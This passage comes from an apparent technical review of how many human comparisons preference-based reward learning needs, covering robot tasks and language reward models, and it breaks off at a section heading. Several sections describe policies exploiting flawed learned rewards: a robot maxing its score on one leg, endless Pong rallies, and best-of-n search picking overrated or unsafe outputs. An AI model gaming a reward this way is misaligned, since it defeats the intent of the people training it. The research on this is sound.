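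In two cases, human labels worked better than simulated ones. Annotators were told to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and this helped it learn to move. In Enduro, a racing game, the score rewards overtaking, which a policy acting at random rarely manages. Annotators gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting policy beat one trained by the same algorithm on the score itself.

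### Better use of each comparison

Later methods reduced the number of comparisons by making better use of the policy's practice. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made two main changes, the first of which improves the opening comparisons. An untrained robot twitches at random, so neither clip is clearly better. PEBBLE therefore trains the policy to explore before anyone compares clips, by rewarding it for reaching states far from those it has already visited. The first comparisons then show a variety of coherent movements.

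The second change is relabelling. Christiano and colleagues used learning algorithms that rely on fresh experience, because rewards calculated by an old version of the reward model soon go out of date. PEBBLE stores all past experience and recalculates the rewards for it whenever the reward model changes. The policy can then learn from old experience as well as new, so it needs less practice and fewer rounds of comparisons.

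Both teams also taught robots and game agents behaviours for which no reward function existed, and supplied the votes themselves:

| Behaviour | Human comparisons | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Cart swinging a pole | 50 | PEBBLE |
| Hopper doing a backflip | 50 | PEBBLE |
| Four-legged robot waving a front leg | 200 | PEBBLE |
| Two-legged robot walking naturally | 200 | PEBBLE |
| Half-Cheetah robot moving forward on one leg | 800 | Christiano and colleagues |
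| Hopper doing repeated backflips | 900 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Car keeping level with traffic in Enduro | about 1,300 | Christiano and colleagues |

The drop from 900 comparisons to 50 for a backflip does not come from a controlled test. Each method's designers made the comparisons themselves, knowing what they wanted, and judged the results by watching videos. The earlier robot also had to land upright and flip again.

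The natural walk shows what human comparisons can add to a written reward. When Lee and colleagues first trained the two-legged robot on the benchmark's standard reward function, it earned the maximum score by moving on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to use both legs.

Tests with simulated labels allow a fairer comparison between the methods. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method fell short of its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. PEBBLE's budgets were larger for six tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, ranging from 2,500 to 50,000 labels. Many such tasks have stages, and nobody can compare ways of moving a block until the robot has learned to grasp it.

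### Borrowing from earlier tasks

At three to five seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take a person between 42 and 69 hours. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reduced the number needed by training the reward model on other tasks first. For example, comparisons about opening windows and drawers can teach it things that also apply to doors.

The researchers used meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that adapt quickly. Training on ten earlier tasks produced a reward model that needed only a few adjustments to fit a new task. Each time more comparisons about the new task arrived, the software went back to those starting weights and adapted them again, using all the new task's comparisons. This worked better than continuing to train the pretrained model.

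This method reached success rates near 100% on almost all of six new robot-arm tasks with one-twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budgets (2,500 labels instead of 50,000, for example). All the labels were simulated, including those for the ten earlier tasks, which the researchers generated from known reward functions. The saving applies only to the new task, so a developer without labels from related tasks would have to collect those too.

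Hejna and Sadigh also tested the method with human comparisons on four simulated tasks, including closing a window and closing a door. Their method learned to close the window, while PEBBLE failed completely. PEBBLE did make progress on the door, probably because slamming the arm into it is enough. The pretrained reward model steered the robot towards objects from the start, which may be why users found the resulting clips easier to tell apart. Even so, users skipped some comparisons, and some of their answers to others contradicted the true reward.

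The researchers also tested the method on a physical robot arm, using policies trained in simulation. The arm came within about 6 centimetres of a target, compared with 10 to 13 centimetres using PEBBLE. The pretraining for this test used simulated labels, so the result is evidence that the learned behaviour transfers to hardware, but not that a few human answers would have been enough to produce it.

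### Letting another model answer most comparisons

General-purpose AI models are another source of prior knowledge. A vision-language embedding model represents pictures and sentences in the same numerical space, so how close a camera image is to the words "open the door" roughly measures progress on that task. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, add up this measure over each segment and label the segment with the higher total as preferred. These labels take almost no effort to produce, but policies trained on the raw measure alone did not achieve meaningful success.

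Their method, ROVED, therefore checks each of the embedding model's labels against the reward model's prediction. It keeps the label if the two roughly agree and reverses it if they disagree very strongly. It sends a limited number of the uncertain cases in between to a more reliable source, called an oracle. The oracle's answers train the reward model and also correct the embedding model.

On eight robot-arm tasks, this method matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer oracle labels. When the researchers reused a corrected embedding model on a related task, such as going from closing a window to opening one, the reduction rose to between 75% and 90%. In the best case, the method needed 2,500 oracle labels instead of 25,000.

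The reward model still trained on 30,000 labelled pairs, so the method mainly replaces labels that take a lot of effort to collect with ones that take little. We also can't tell from the results how many human comparisons the method would need. Ghosh and colleagues say a person could act as the oracle, but they describe no human annotators in their experiments. In some runs the oracle was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google model. It took about five seconds per answer, no faster than Christiano and colleagues' annotators.

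### Why simulated labels look better than human ones

Most of the large savings above depend on simulated labels, and most of the programs that generated those labels made no errors. Such a program adds up the true reward in each segment and picks the segment with the larger total, however small the difference. It can therefore settle a pair with a score gap of 0.1 in one judgement, whereas people need about 1,080 votes.

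This advantage is especially large when the software selects pairs that its reward model can't easily separate. Hejna and Sadigh found that such pairs often looked identical to people, since the robot's joints might be in only slightly different positions. The program can still rank these pairs because it reads the exact reward.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark to test how much these methods depend on perfect answers. It has six simulated teachers:

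| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it often errs on close pairs |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer when neither segment shows good behaviour |
| Equal | Calls close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each segment |

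The researchers tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, which never name the wrong winner, but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers. On the harder walking task, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle, so a tie or a refusal to answer does not necessarily waste a comparison.

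If 10% of answers are wrong at random, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits of information instead of one, so even an ideal learner would need almost twice as many comparisons. A neural network can do worse, because it may change its scores to fit the wrong answers. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the reward model to give each recorded answer a probability of 95% instead of 100%, similar to the allowance Christiano and colleagues made for random answers. This helped only slightly with the Mistake teacher.

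None of the six teachers is a realistic person. Each has one flaw at a time, while a real annotator may be short-sighted, inconsistent and tired at once. But people who are paying attention rarely get as many as 10% of obvious comparisons wrong. The benchmark gives good reason to distrust budgets based on perfect labels, but it provides no fixed rate for converting simulated labels into human ones.

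### What a small budget misses

Christiano and colleagues showed that a reward model can miss part of the goal when the comparisons do not cover later behaviour. In one test, they collected all their comparisons at the start of training, when the policy was still poor, and added none later to correct the model. In Pong, the resulting reward model sometimes taught the policy to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies.

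A similar problem appeared in ROVED. Its embedding model is normally also trained to predict which action leads from one camera image to the next, which teaches it how the simulated world behaves. When Ghosh and colleagues removed this training, the robot's success rate rose at first and then fell. The oracle had labelled the behaviour of an early, clumsy policy, and the embedding model could not evaluate the more skilled behaviour that followed.

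Annotators can easily miss rare events even when comparisons continue throughout training. Suppose a robot does something dangerous in one segment out of every 1,000. If the software picks segments at random, 700 comparisons show annotators 1,400 segments, and there is a 25% chance that none contains the dangerous behaviour. If it happens once in 10,000 segments, the chance is 87%. Even if the behaviour appears once or twice, those comparisons are weak evidence about how bad it is. One remedy is to design surroundings in which important differences appear, as CRED does, but the designers must already know which aspects to vary.

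It is also unclear how well these rewards work when the environment changes. The Enduro agent that learned to keep level with traffic had trouble when the game's background changed. In Katz and colleagues' driving study, the other car followed the same path in every scenario, so high accuracy there is little evidence of how well the reward would work at junctions or around pedestrians. *B-Pref* did not examine in depth whether learned rewards still work when a robot starts from a different position or operates under different physics.

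Hand-built features have an advantage here, because the distance a robot travels on asphalt means the same thing in any city. A neural network may instead rely on details that happened to accompany good behaviour in the training clips. Pretraining on earlier tasks helps only if the new task resembles them. If the new task is very different, Hejna and Sadigh expect training a reward model from scratch to work better than adapting a pretrained one, but that would again require the larger number of comparisons.

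## How a language reward model's accuracy grows with its dataset

A robot task usually has one goal, whereas a language reward model may have to score answers to anything a user asks. Developers train these models on anywhere from a few thousand to tens of millions of comparisons. Accuracy usually rises over that range, but each extra point takes more comparisons than the last, and on some tests it stops rising early.

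### The first measurements, 2019 and 2020

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained reward models on top of OpenAI's 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2. Annotators picked the best of four outputs, so each choice could carry up to two bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two outputs. In two of the tasks, the model being trained continued a passage from a book. Annotators favoured cheerful writing in one task and vividly descriptive writing in the other.

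The team measured how often people preferred the trained policy's writing, not the reward model's held-out accuracy. With 5,000 human choices, people preferred the trained policy's writing to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Using 20,000 choices made little difference, as the policies trained on 5,000 still won 48% and 47% of direct comparisons with those trained on 20,000. Results got worse only with fewer than 5,000 choices.

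Summarising was harder, and performance did not rise steadily with the number of human choices. On Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 choices beat one trained with 15,000 in 79% of cases, but beat one trained with 30,000 in only 40%. On news articles, the 60,000-choice policy beat the 30,000-choice one and narrowly lost to the 15,000-choice one. Results vary a lot between training runs, and repeating runs with human annotators was expensive.

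The labels also favored summaries that copied from the source. Policies trained on 60,000 choices mostly copied whole sentences, and annotators preferred their Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy. On Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other's choices about 60% of the time but with the annotators' only 46% (guessing would give 25%).

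For OpenAI's next project, Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches and supervised annotators more closely. They then measured how accuracy grew with data and model size. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, and tested them on held-out comparisons from the same project. Doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy and doubling the model's size added about 1.8, so doubling the model's size helped about as much as tripling the data.

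Increasing the dataset from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons doubles it three times and adds about 3.3 points of accuracy. The first of those points took about 7,000 extra comparisons and the last about 30,000. If the trend continued, ten more points would take about 35 million comparisons. It cannot continue indefinitely, because annotator disagreement limits accuracy, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single person.

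That model also worked on news summaries, which it had never been trained on. It matched annotators' choices 66.5% of the time, while annotators matched each other 66.9% of the time. With annotator agreement at 66.9%, the highest accuracy a model could reach is anywhere between 67% and 79%, so this one may have been close to the limit or well below it. It was clearly biased towards longer summaries. When annotators improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

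### A small budget that failed

In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, the writer Gwern describes using Ziegler and colleagues' published code to try to improve a small version of GPT-2 that composed folk tunes in text notation. Between November 2019 and January 2020, Gwern rated about 7,400 pairs of tunes, which took more than 40 hours at about ten seconds of listening per tune. The training brought no improvement, as Gwern preferred the trained policy's tunes in 93 of 210 pairs in a final blind test.

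Gwern's main suspicion is that 7,400 ratings were too few for something as subtle as musical quality. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 choices for cheerfulness, but they cite earlier evidence that pretrained language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few labelled examples. For cheerfulness, the comparisons mainly had to set the weight on a feature the network already computed. A network pretrained on tune notation may not already compute a feature for good melody, in which case the comparisons have to create one.

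The choice of pairs may have made this harder. Ziegler and colleagues' annotators compared continuations of the same passage, whereas Gwern compared unrelated tunes that differed in every respect, so it was hard to tell from a vote which difference mattered. Gwern likens the problem to running an experiment on random strangers instead of identical twins.

A script also automatically labelled broken or endlessly repetitive tunes as losers. These simulated labels made up about 18,000 of the 25,500 training pairs, and Gwern worries that the reward model learned mainly to detect faulty notation. The policy still kept collapsing into repeated notes and phrases during training. Gwern also never searched systematically for better training settings. The failure has many possible causes, so it does not establish how many comparisons music needs, but it is a reason not to assume that a number of comparisons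 that was enough for one quality will be enough for another.

### How the dataset changes the curve

The gain of 1.1 points per doubling came from one task and one group of annotators. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) measured the effect of dataset size using four public datasets of between 30,000 and 200,000 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues also used three of them: HH-RLHF (human labels), UltraFeedback (AI-generated labels) and SafeRLHF. The fourth, LMSYS, contains votes by chatbot users. The reward models had 350 million, 1 billion or 7 billion parameters.

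On held-out comparisons from the same dataset, SafeRLHF gave the largest average accuracy gain per doubling of the training data, between 2.4% and 4.7% depending on the model. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones, as one would expect if larger pretrained models already have more of the necessary features. Shen and colleagues also cite Meta's Llama 2 project, whose reward models were still improving at 2.9 million comparisons.

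The team then tested the same reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of answer pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety. Adding more data from the same source often did not help and sometimes lowered scores. SafeRLHF gave the best results on safety at every size, and 10,000 comparisons from it outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. A developer who measured only held-out accuracy would see it rise steadily and could miss that the reward model was not improving on the questions users ask.

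### Fifteen million forum votes

Paying annotators for millions of comparisons is rarely practical. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes that people had already cast on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each question, they took two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and treated the one with the higher net vote as preferred, which gave about 15 million pairs. Unlike an annotator, a forum voter may not have read both answers.

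The reward model's accuracy depended on which forum's votes it was trained on. The same 7-billion-parameter model, trained separately on 800,000 pairs from each forum, predicted chatbot users' choices 62.8% of the time with StackExchange votes, 60.2% with Quora votes and 55.1% with Reddit votes. StackExchange's mathematics board alone did as well as the whole network, at 62.9%, so votes on mathematics answers evidently help predict what people like in general.

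Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the full dataset and tracked their loss on three kinds of test.

| Kind of test | What the reward model has to recognise | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | A well-written answer that is off topic, incomplete or contains a planted error | Loss fell steadily at all three sizes |
| Objective | The correct answer to a question about mathematics, code or science, for example | No improvement at 1.5 billion parameters, mixed results at 7 billion, steady improvement at 72 billion |
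| Subjective | The answer that chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 preferred | Loss soon levelled off or rose at all three sizes |

The reward model probably improves steadily on adversarial tests because it learns to use length first and content later. Forum voters tend to favour longer answers, so length is an easy cue. Very early in training, the model was right in 82% of held-out forum pairs where the preferred answer was longer, but in only 57% of those where it was shorter. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly constant, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. To improve on the second group without getting worse on the first, the model needs features that reflect the content of an answer. Adversarial tests consist largely of pairs where superficial cues favour the wrong answer, so accuracy on them rises as the model learns these features.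 The length bias in Stiennon and colleagues' reward model may also have been partly due to too little data.

If the pretrained network cannot tell a correct proof from a wrong one, training cannot teach it to reward correctness, however many votes favour correct proofs. This would explain why the smallest model improved on none of the objective tests and the largest improved on all of them. On the hardest questions, such as graduate-level science, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse with more data.

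The subjective results are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues attribute them mainly to style. Chatbot users and GPT-4 often reward long, heavily formatted answers, while Wang and colleagues' reward model relied less on style as it trained. They therefore adjusted the scores statistically for length and formatting. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion one, but the loss still did not fall as the dataset grew. The adjustment also made almost no difference on HelpSteer2, a set of judgements by trained annotators, where more data did not improve results either. Style can therefore be only part of the explanation, and Wang and colleagues leave the rest open.

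Measuring loss instead of accuracy may also matter, because loss can rise while accuracy stays the same on a test where people disagree. Suppose that 70% of users prefer answer A in every pair, and the reward model always scores A higher. If its score gap grows from 1 to 3 during training, its accuracy stays at 70%, but its average loss rises from 0.61 to 0.95 because it becomes too confident.

Disagreement is likely to be common in the chatbot users' votes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) built this test from 16,038 pairs of answers on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. The votes came from 6,120 people writing in more than 100 languages, and nobody trained them to apply a common standard.

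### What forum votes save later

A developer can train on forum votes first and on a smaller set of purpose-made comparisons afterwards. Wang and colleagues tried this with three datasets, and compared the results with reward models that had skipped the forum stage. These are the accuracies for the 72-billion-parameter model, adjusted for style:

| Second dataset | Comparisons | Chatbot users' votes, without and with forum training | Mathematics answers, without and with forum training |
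|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | about 7,000 | 64.8% → 66.7% | 69.9% → 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback | about 100,000 | 65.1% → 66.9% | 72.8% → 78.2% |
| RLHFlow | about 800,000 | 68.1% → 68.9% | 79.4% → 83.0% |

Forum training helped most with the smallest dataset. After forum training, reward models trained on the 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons scored higher on 16 of 18 reward-model tests than those trained on UltraFeedback's 100,000 without forum training. They still scored lower than those trained on RLHFlow's 800,000 on both tests in the table. Most of the benefit came from the first 5 million forum pairs, although adding more usually helped further.

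Forum votes explain only part of the apparent reduction of 93,000 comparisons. Some of it comes from better labels, since HelpSteer2's come from trained annotators and UltraFeedback's from GPT-4, and the two datasets were nearly equal on chatbot users' votes even without forum training. Forum training also gave no consistent benefit on safety tests for the 72-billion-parameter model. The improvements of more than 5% that Wang and colleagues emphasise are relative, so an increase from 60.8% to 69.3% on a coding test counts as 14%.

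### Seven thousand careful comparisons or 26 million

HelpSteer2 is the usual example of a small dataset that works well. NVIDIA had several annotators judge each item under detailed guidelines. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added human choices to the original ratings and left out comparisons where the annotators' preferences averaged close to zero. A reward model that used both ratings and choices scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest of any model on 1 October 2024.

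Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, took the opposite route. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million, using a small amount of human work to guide a large amount of automatic checking:

1. Annotators check a small set of comparisons. They may use search engines and AI assistants, but make the final judgement themselves.
2. The current reward model is tested on these comparisons, and software looks for unchecked ones that resemble its mistakes.
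3. Several language models label the new comparisons. Their prompts include similar examples that people have already checked.
4. After eight rounds and about a million comparisons, the process becomes fully automatic. If the reward model agrees with a comparison's existing label, the label usually stands. If not, language models decide. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked data, provides another filter.

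The final labels are therefore mostly machine-made or machine-approved. Liu and colleagues compared the resulting reward models with earlier ones on seven benchmarks:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Chatbot users' votes | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, trained with HelpSteer2 | 93.9 | 64.2 | 71.6 |
| Earlier Skywork model, 8 billion parameters, about 80,000 comparisons | 93.1 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
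| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters, 26 million comparisons | 96.4 | 77.3 | 85.8 |

A few thousand careful comparisons look almost as good as 26 million on RewardBench, but much worse on the other tests. The 77.3% accuracy on chatbot users' votes also shows that disagreement between users cannot explain why WorldPM's subjective accuracy stayed flat in the mid-60s. It suggests that subjective accuracy can grow with more data when the data suit the test.

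A reward model's accuracy also depends on whether the comparisons in its dataset have been checked. In an early version of the project, Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked comparisons, and the reward model did no better than the one they had started with. Adding checked comparisons kept improving it. With 290,000 checked comparisons, 1.8% of the 16 million then available, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

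In a test of the first round, checking by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, the score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and two answers, to 72.1 when they also had a description of what to look for, and to 74.2 when they followed the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools.

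The choice of pretrained model also makes a large difference. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models of about 8 billion parameters on the same 26 million comparisons. The Llama model averaged 85.8 and the Qwen model 79.3. This 6.5-point gap is larger than the gain that 50 times as much data would bring under Stiennon and colleagues' trend.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, found further signs that public datasets contain many doubtful labels. They used an independent reward model to score the answers in five datasets that developers use to train policies directly. In four of the five, it scored the rejected answer higher in 20% to 30% of comparisons. Some of these disagreements will be the reward model's mistakes, or involve answers of similar quality. Still, a filtered mixture of the five produced better policies than the best single dataset,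 despite being 30% smaller.

### How much harm wrong labels do

Although careful checking helps, reward models can tolerate many random labelling errors. Shen and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the training comparisons. With 30% of labels swapped, most of their reward models kept more than 90% of their peak accuracy on held-out comparisons.

Random errors do limited damage because the better answer keeps its majority at any error rate below one half. If 62% of annotators prefer answer A and 30% of all votes are then reversed at random, A still gets 55%. A reward model with enough data would therefore learn the same order, but it would need more comparisons. A 30% error rate shrinks the lead over 50% to two fifths of its former size, and since the votes needed grow with the inverse square of the lead, close pairs need about six times as many. If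 accuracy grows by only a point or so per doubling of the dataset, losing five sixths of the useful data lowers accuracy by about three points.

Shen and colleagues measure the share of its peak accuracy that a reward model keeps, which makes the models look more robust than they are. If peak accuracy is 70%, guessing would be right 50% of the time, which is 71% of the peak. A 7-billion-parameter model kept 79% of its peak accuracy on HH-RLHF. With a peak of 70%, its accuracy would have fallen to 55%, and it would have lost about three quarters of its improvement over guessing. A model that kept 95% would have lost less than a fifth of that improvement.

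Swapping more labels also moved predicted probabilities towards 50%, so the reward models ranked answers similarly but with smaller gaps between scores. This made their confidence more realistic. On UltraFeedback, the average mismatch between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. Smaller gaps can still slow policy training, an effect that accuracy does not measure. This may partly explain why the robot-learning methods in *B-Pref* performed worse at an error rate of only 10%, though they also had far less data and no pretrained language model.

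Random swaps are a mild kind of error because they don't consistently favour one kind of answer. When annotators consistently prefer copied sentences or long answers, extra comparisons reinforce the wrong rule in the reward model. Liu and colleagues' human checkers could correct these consistent mistakes, which may be why checking helped much more than the swapping experiment would suggest.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether very different answers make better training pairs. They compared training on pairs whose answers had dissimilar meanings, as measured by a separate text model, with training on the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Dissimilar answers often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt, so this result does not contradict Gwern's suspicion about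 unrelated tunes.

### Budgets below 5,000 comparisons

The human-label curve from Stiennon and colleagues starts at 8,000 comparisons, and HelpSteer2 provides a single point at about 7,000. Below 5,000, the evidence described here comes mainly from Ziegler and colleagues' two writing styles. Those styles were unusually easy to learn, and there are no measurements of held-out accuracy for them. A small team planning to collect 1,000 comparisons therefore has little evidence about how accurate its reward model will be.

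Cost is one reason for the shortage of data. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, puts a relatively small contract with a labelling company at about $500,000 over six weeks. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. Many teams use AI labels or ready-made reward models instead of collecting human judgements.

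*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gets more out of each human choice by using the time an annotator takes to answer as a clue to how strong the preference is. If someone picks A over B in 1.2 seconds and C over D in 2.3 seconds, the method trains the reward model to give the first pair the larger score gap. It compares times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those by one annotator, because some people are faster than others. In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. Real response times are noisier because they can also depend on text length and distraction, so the saving with human annotators could be smaller.

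The following results put budgets and accuracies side by side:

| Result | Comparisons | Source of labels | Parameters | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | about 64,000 | Paid annotators | 6.7 billion | Annotators' choices between news summaries | 66.5% |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | about 7,000 | Trained annotators | 70 billion | RewardBench | 94.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 only | about 7,000 | Trained annotators | 72 billion | Chatbot users' votes, adjusted for style | 64.8% |
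| Wang and colleagues, forum votes then HelpSteer2 | 15 million, then about 7,000 | Forum voters, then trained annotators | 72 billion | Chatbot users' votes, adjusted for style | 66.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, UltraFeedback only | about 100,000 | GPT-4 | 72 billion | Chatbot users' votes, adjusted for style | 65.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, StackExchange only | 800,000 | Forum voters | 7 billion | Chatbot users' votes | 62.8% |
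| Liu and colleagues | 26 million | Mostly AI, guided by human checks | 8 billion | Chatbot users' votes | 77.3% |

The rows do not form a single curve of accuracy against dataset size. Equally good reward models could score 94.1% on RewardBench and 66.5% on news summaries, because most RewardBench pairs have a clearly better answer while annotators often disagree about summaries. The style adjustment fits extra weights for length and formatting to the test data, so adjusted and unadjusted accuracies differ even on the same votes. The models also vary tenfold in size and come from different families. Wang and colleagues compared HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback using the same model and test, but even these two datasets differ in their prompts, answers and source of labels as well as in their number of comparisons.

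## How dataset size limits the gain from training on a reward model

The accuracies above come from fixed sets of test pairs, whereas training a policy involves searching for the outputs that the reward model scores highest. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A reward model trained on fewer comparisons tends to overrate more outputs, so dataset size limits how much a policy can gain from the search.

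### How search finds overrated outputs

Suppose the quality of a chatbot's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score for each answer is its quality plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. On random pairs of answers, this reward model gives the better one the higher score 75% of the time. If a developer uses it to pick the best of 100 answers, half of the winner's lead over the average score is error. The winner's quality is about 1.8 above average, compared with 2.5 for a perfect reward model.

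A reward model trained on fewer comparisons makes larger errors. If their standard deviation is 2, the model ranks 65% of random pairs correctly, the highest-scoring response is only 1.1 above average in quality, and four fifths of its lead over the average score is error.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed the same effect in a robot simulator, using deliberate errors instead of preference data. A program predicted the outcome of each candidate action, with random errors of about 10 centimetres in the positions of objects, and chose only among actions it predicted to be safe. It picked an unsafe action in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates, and in 161 when it had 75 candidates at the same moments.

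Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on a fixed benchmark can mislead, because training applies the reward model only to the current policy's outputs, which may differ from those in the test set. Wen and colleagues, using simulated labels, tried testing on answers from the policy's own starting model, but this did not consistently improve predictions of the final policy's quality. The quality of the test answers mattered more. For PPO, the most informative test pairs were those whose preferred answer ranked near the top.

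Reward models tend to be less accurate when both answers in a pair have high scores. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports this for reward models that the AI company Anthropic trained on human comparisons. Accuracy fell partly because good answers are closer together in quality and rarer in the training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a low enough average error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic datasets can still lead to a bad policy, and similar problems remain when developers penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point.

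In *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), one author compared 300 pairs of clips of a simulated robot arm opening a drawer, without knowing which clip was better. Excluding ties, 97.6% of the choices matched the true ranking. A planner then used a reward model trained on the choices to score 256 variations on the plan of a policy that could already open the drawer, and executed their weighted average. The drawer opened in all 20 runs when the weights favoured high scores only slightly, but in none of 20 when they favoured high scores strongly.

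They also varied the number of simulated labels. With 500 labels, harder search lowered the true return on the drawer task from 707 to 504. With 2,000, it raised the return from 899 to 948. But on a task where the arm slides a plate, harder search cut the return from 977 to 319 even with 2,000 labels.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking true quality throughout training takes a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and used the gold model to measure the quality of the results.

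They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, K, between the optimised policy and the one it started from. K is the average, over the optimised policy's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. If every output has become 100 times likelier, K is 4.6. For best-of-n sampling, K is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a K of 5.9.

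The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. With d = √K, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d).

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors undo the improvement. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles the maximum gain and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000.

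Results for a single question are much more erratic than the average curve. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Given 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy's score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Given 30,000, it picked potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55.

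Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall in quality, because in the chatbot example, choosing from more answers always improves the winner's quality, though more slowly than its score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the training comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in those comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

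The same pattern appears with human judges. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a policy heavily against a reward model, the model's scores eventually became anti-correlated with people's preferences. Methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the problem too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits how well these policies perform, as judged by GPT-4.

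Gao and colleagues found that more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons to pass this threshold, although the researchers note that some of OpenAI's other internal results contradicted this.

Repeating the same comparisons reduced the loss much less than adding new ones. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Malik and colleagues later found that more than one pass can benefit newer reward models, so the result may not hold everywhere. The threshold of 2,000 comparisons isn't universal either, since robots have learned simple rewards from far fewer.

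α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's number of parameters, but Gao and colleagues admitted that their relationship with dataset size was "not as cleanly described". A developer could see from their results that more comparisons help, but had no formula for how much.

### A limit on the gain from M comparisons

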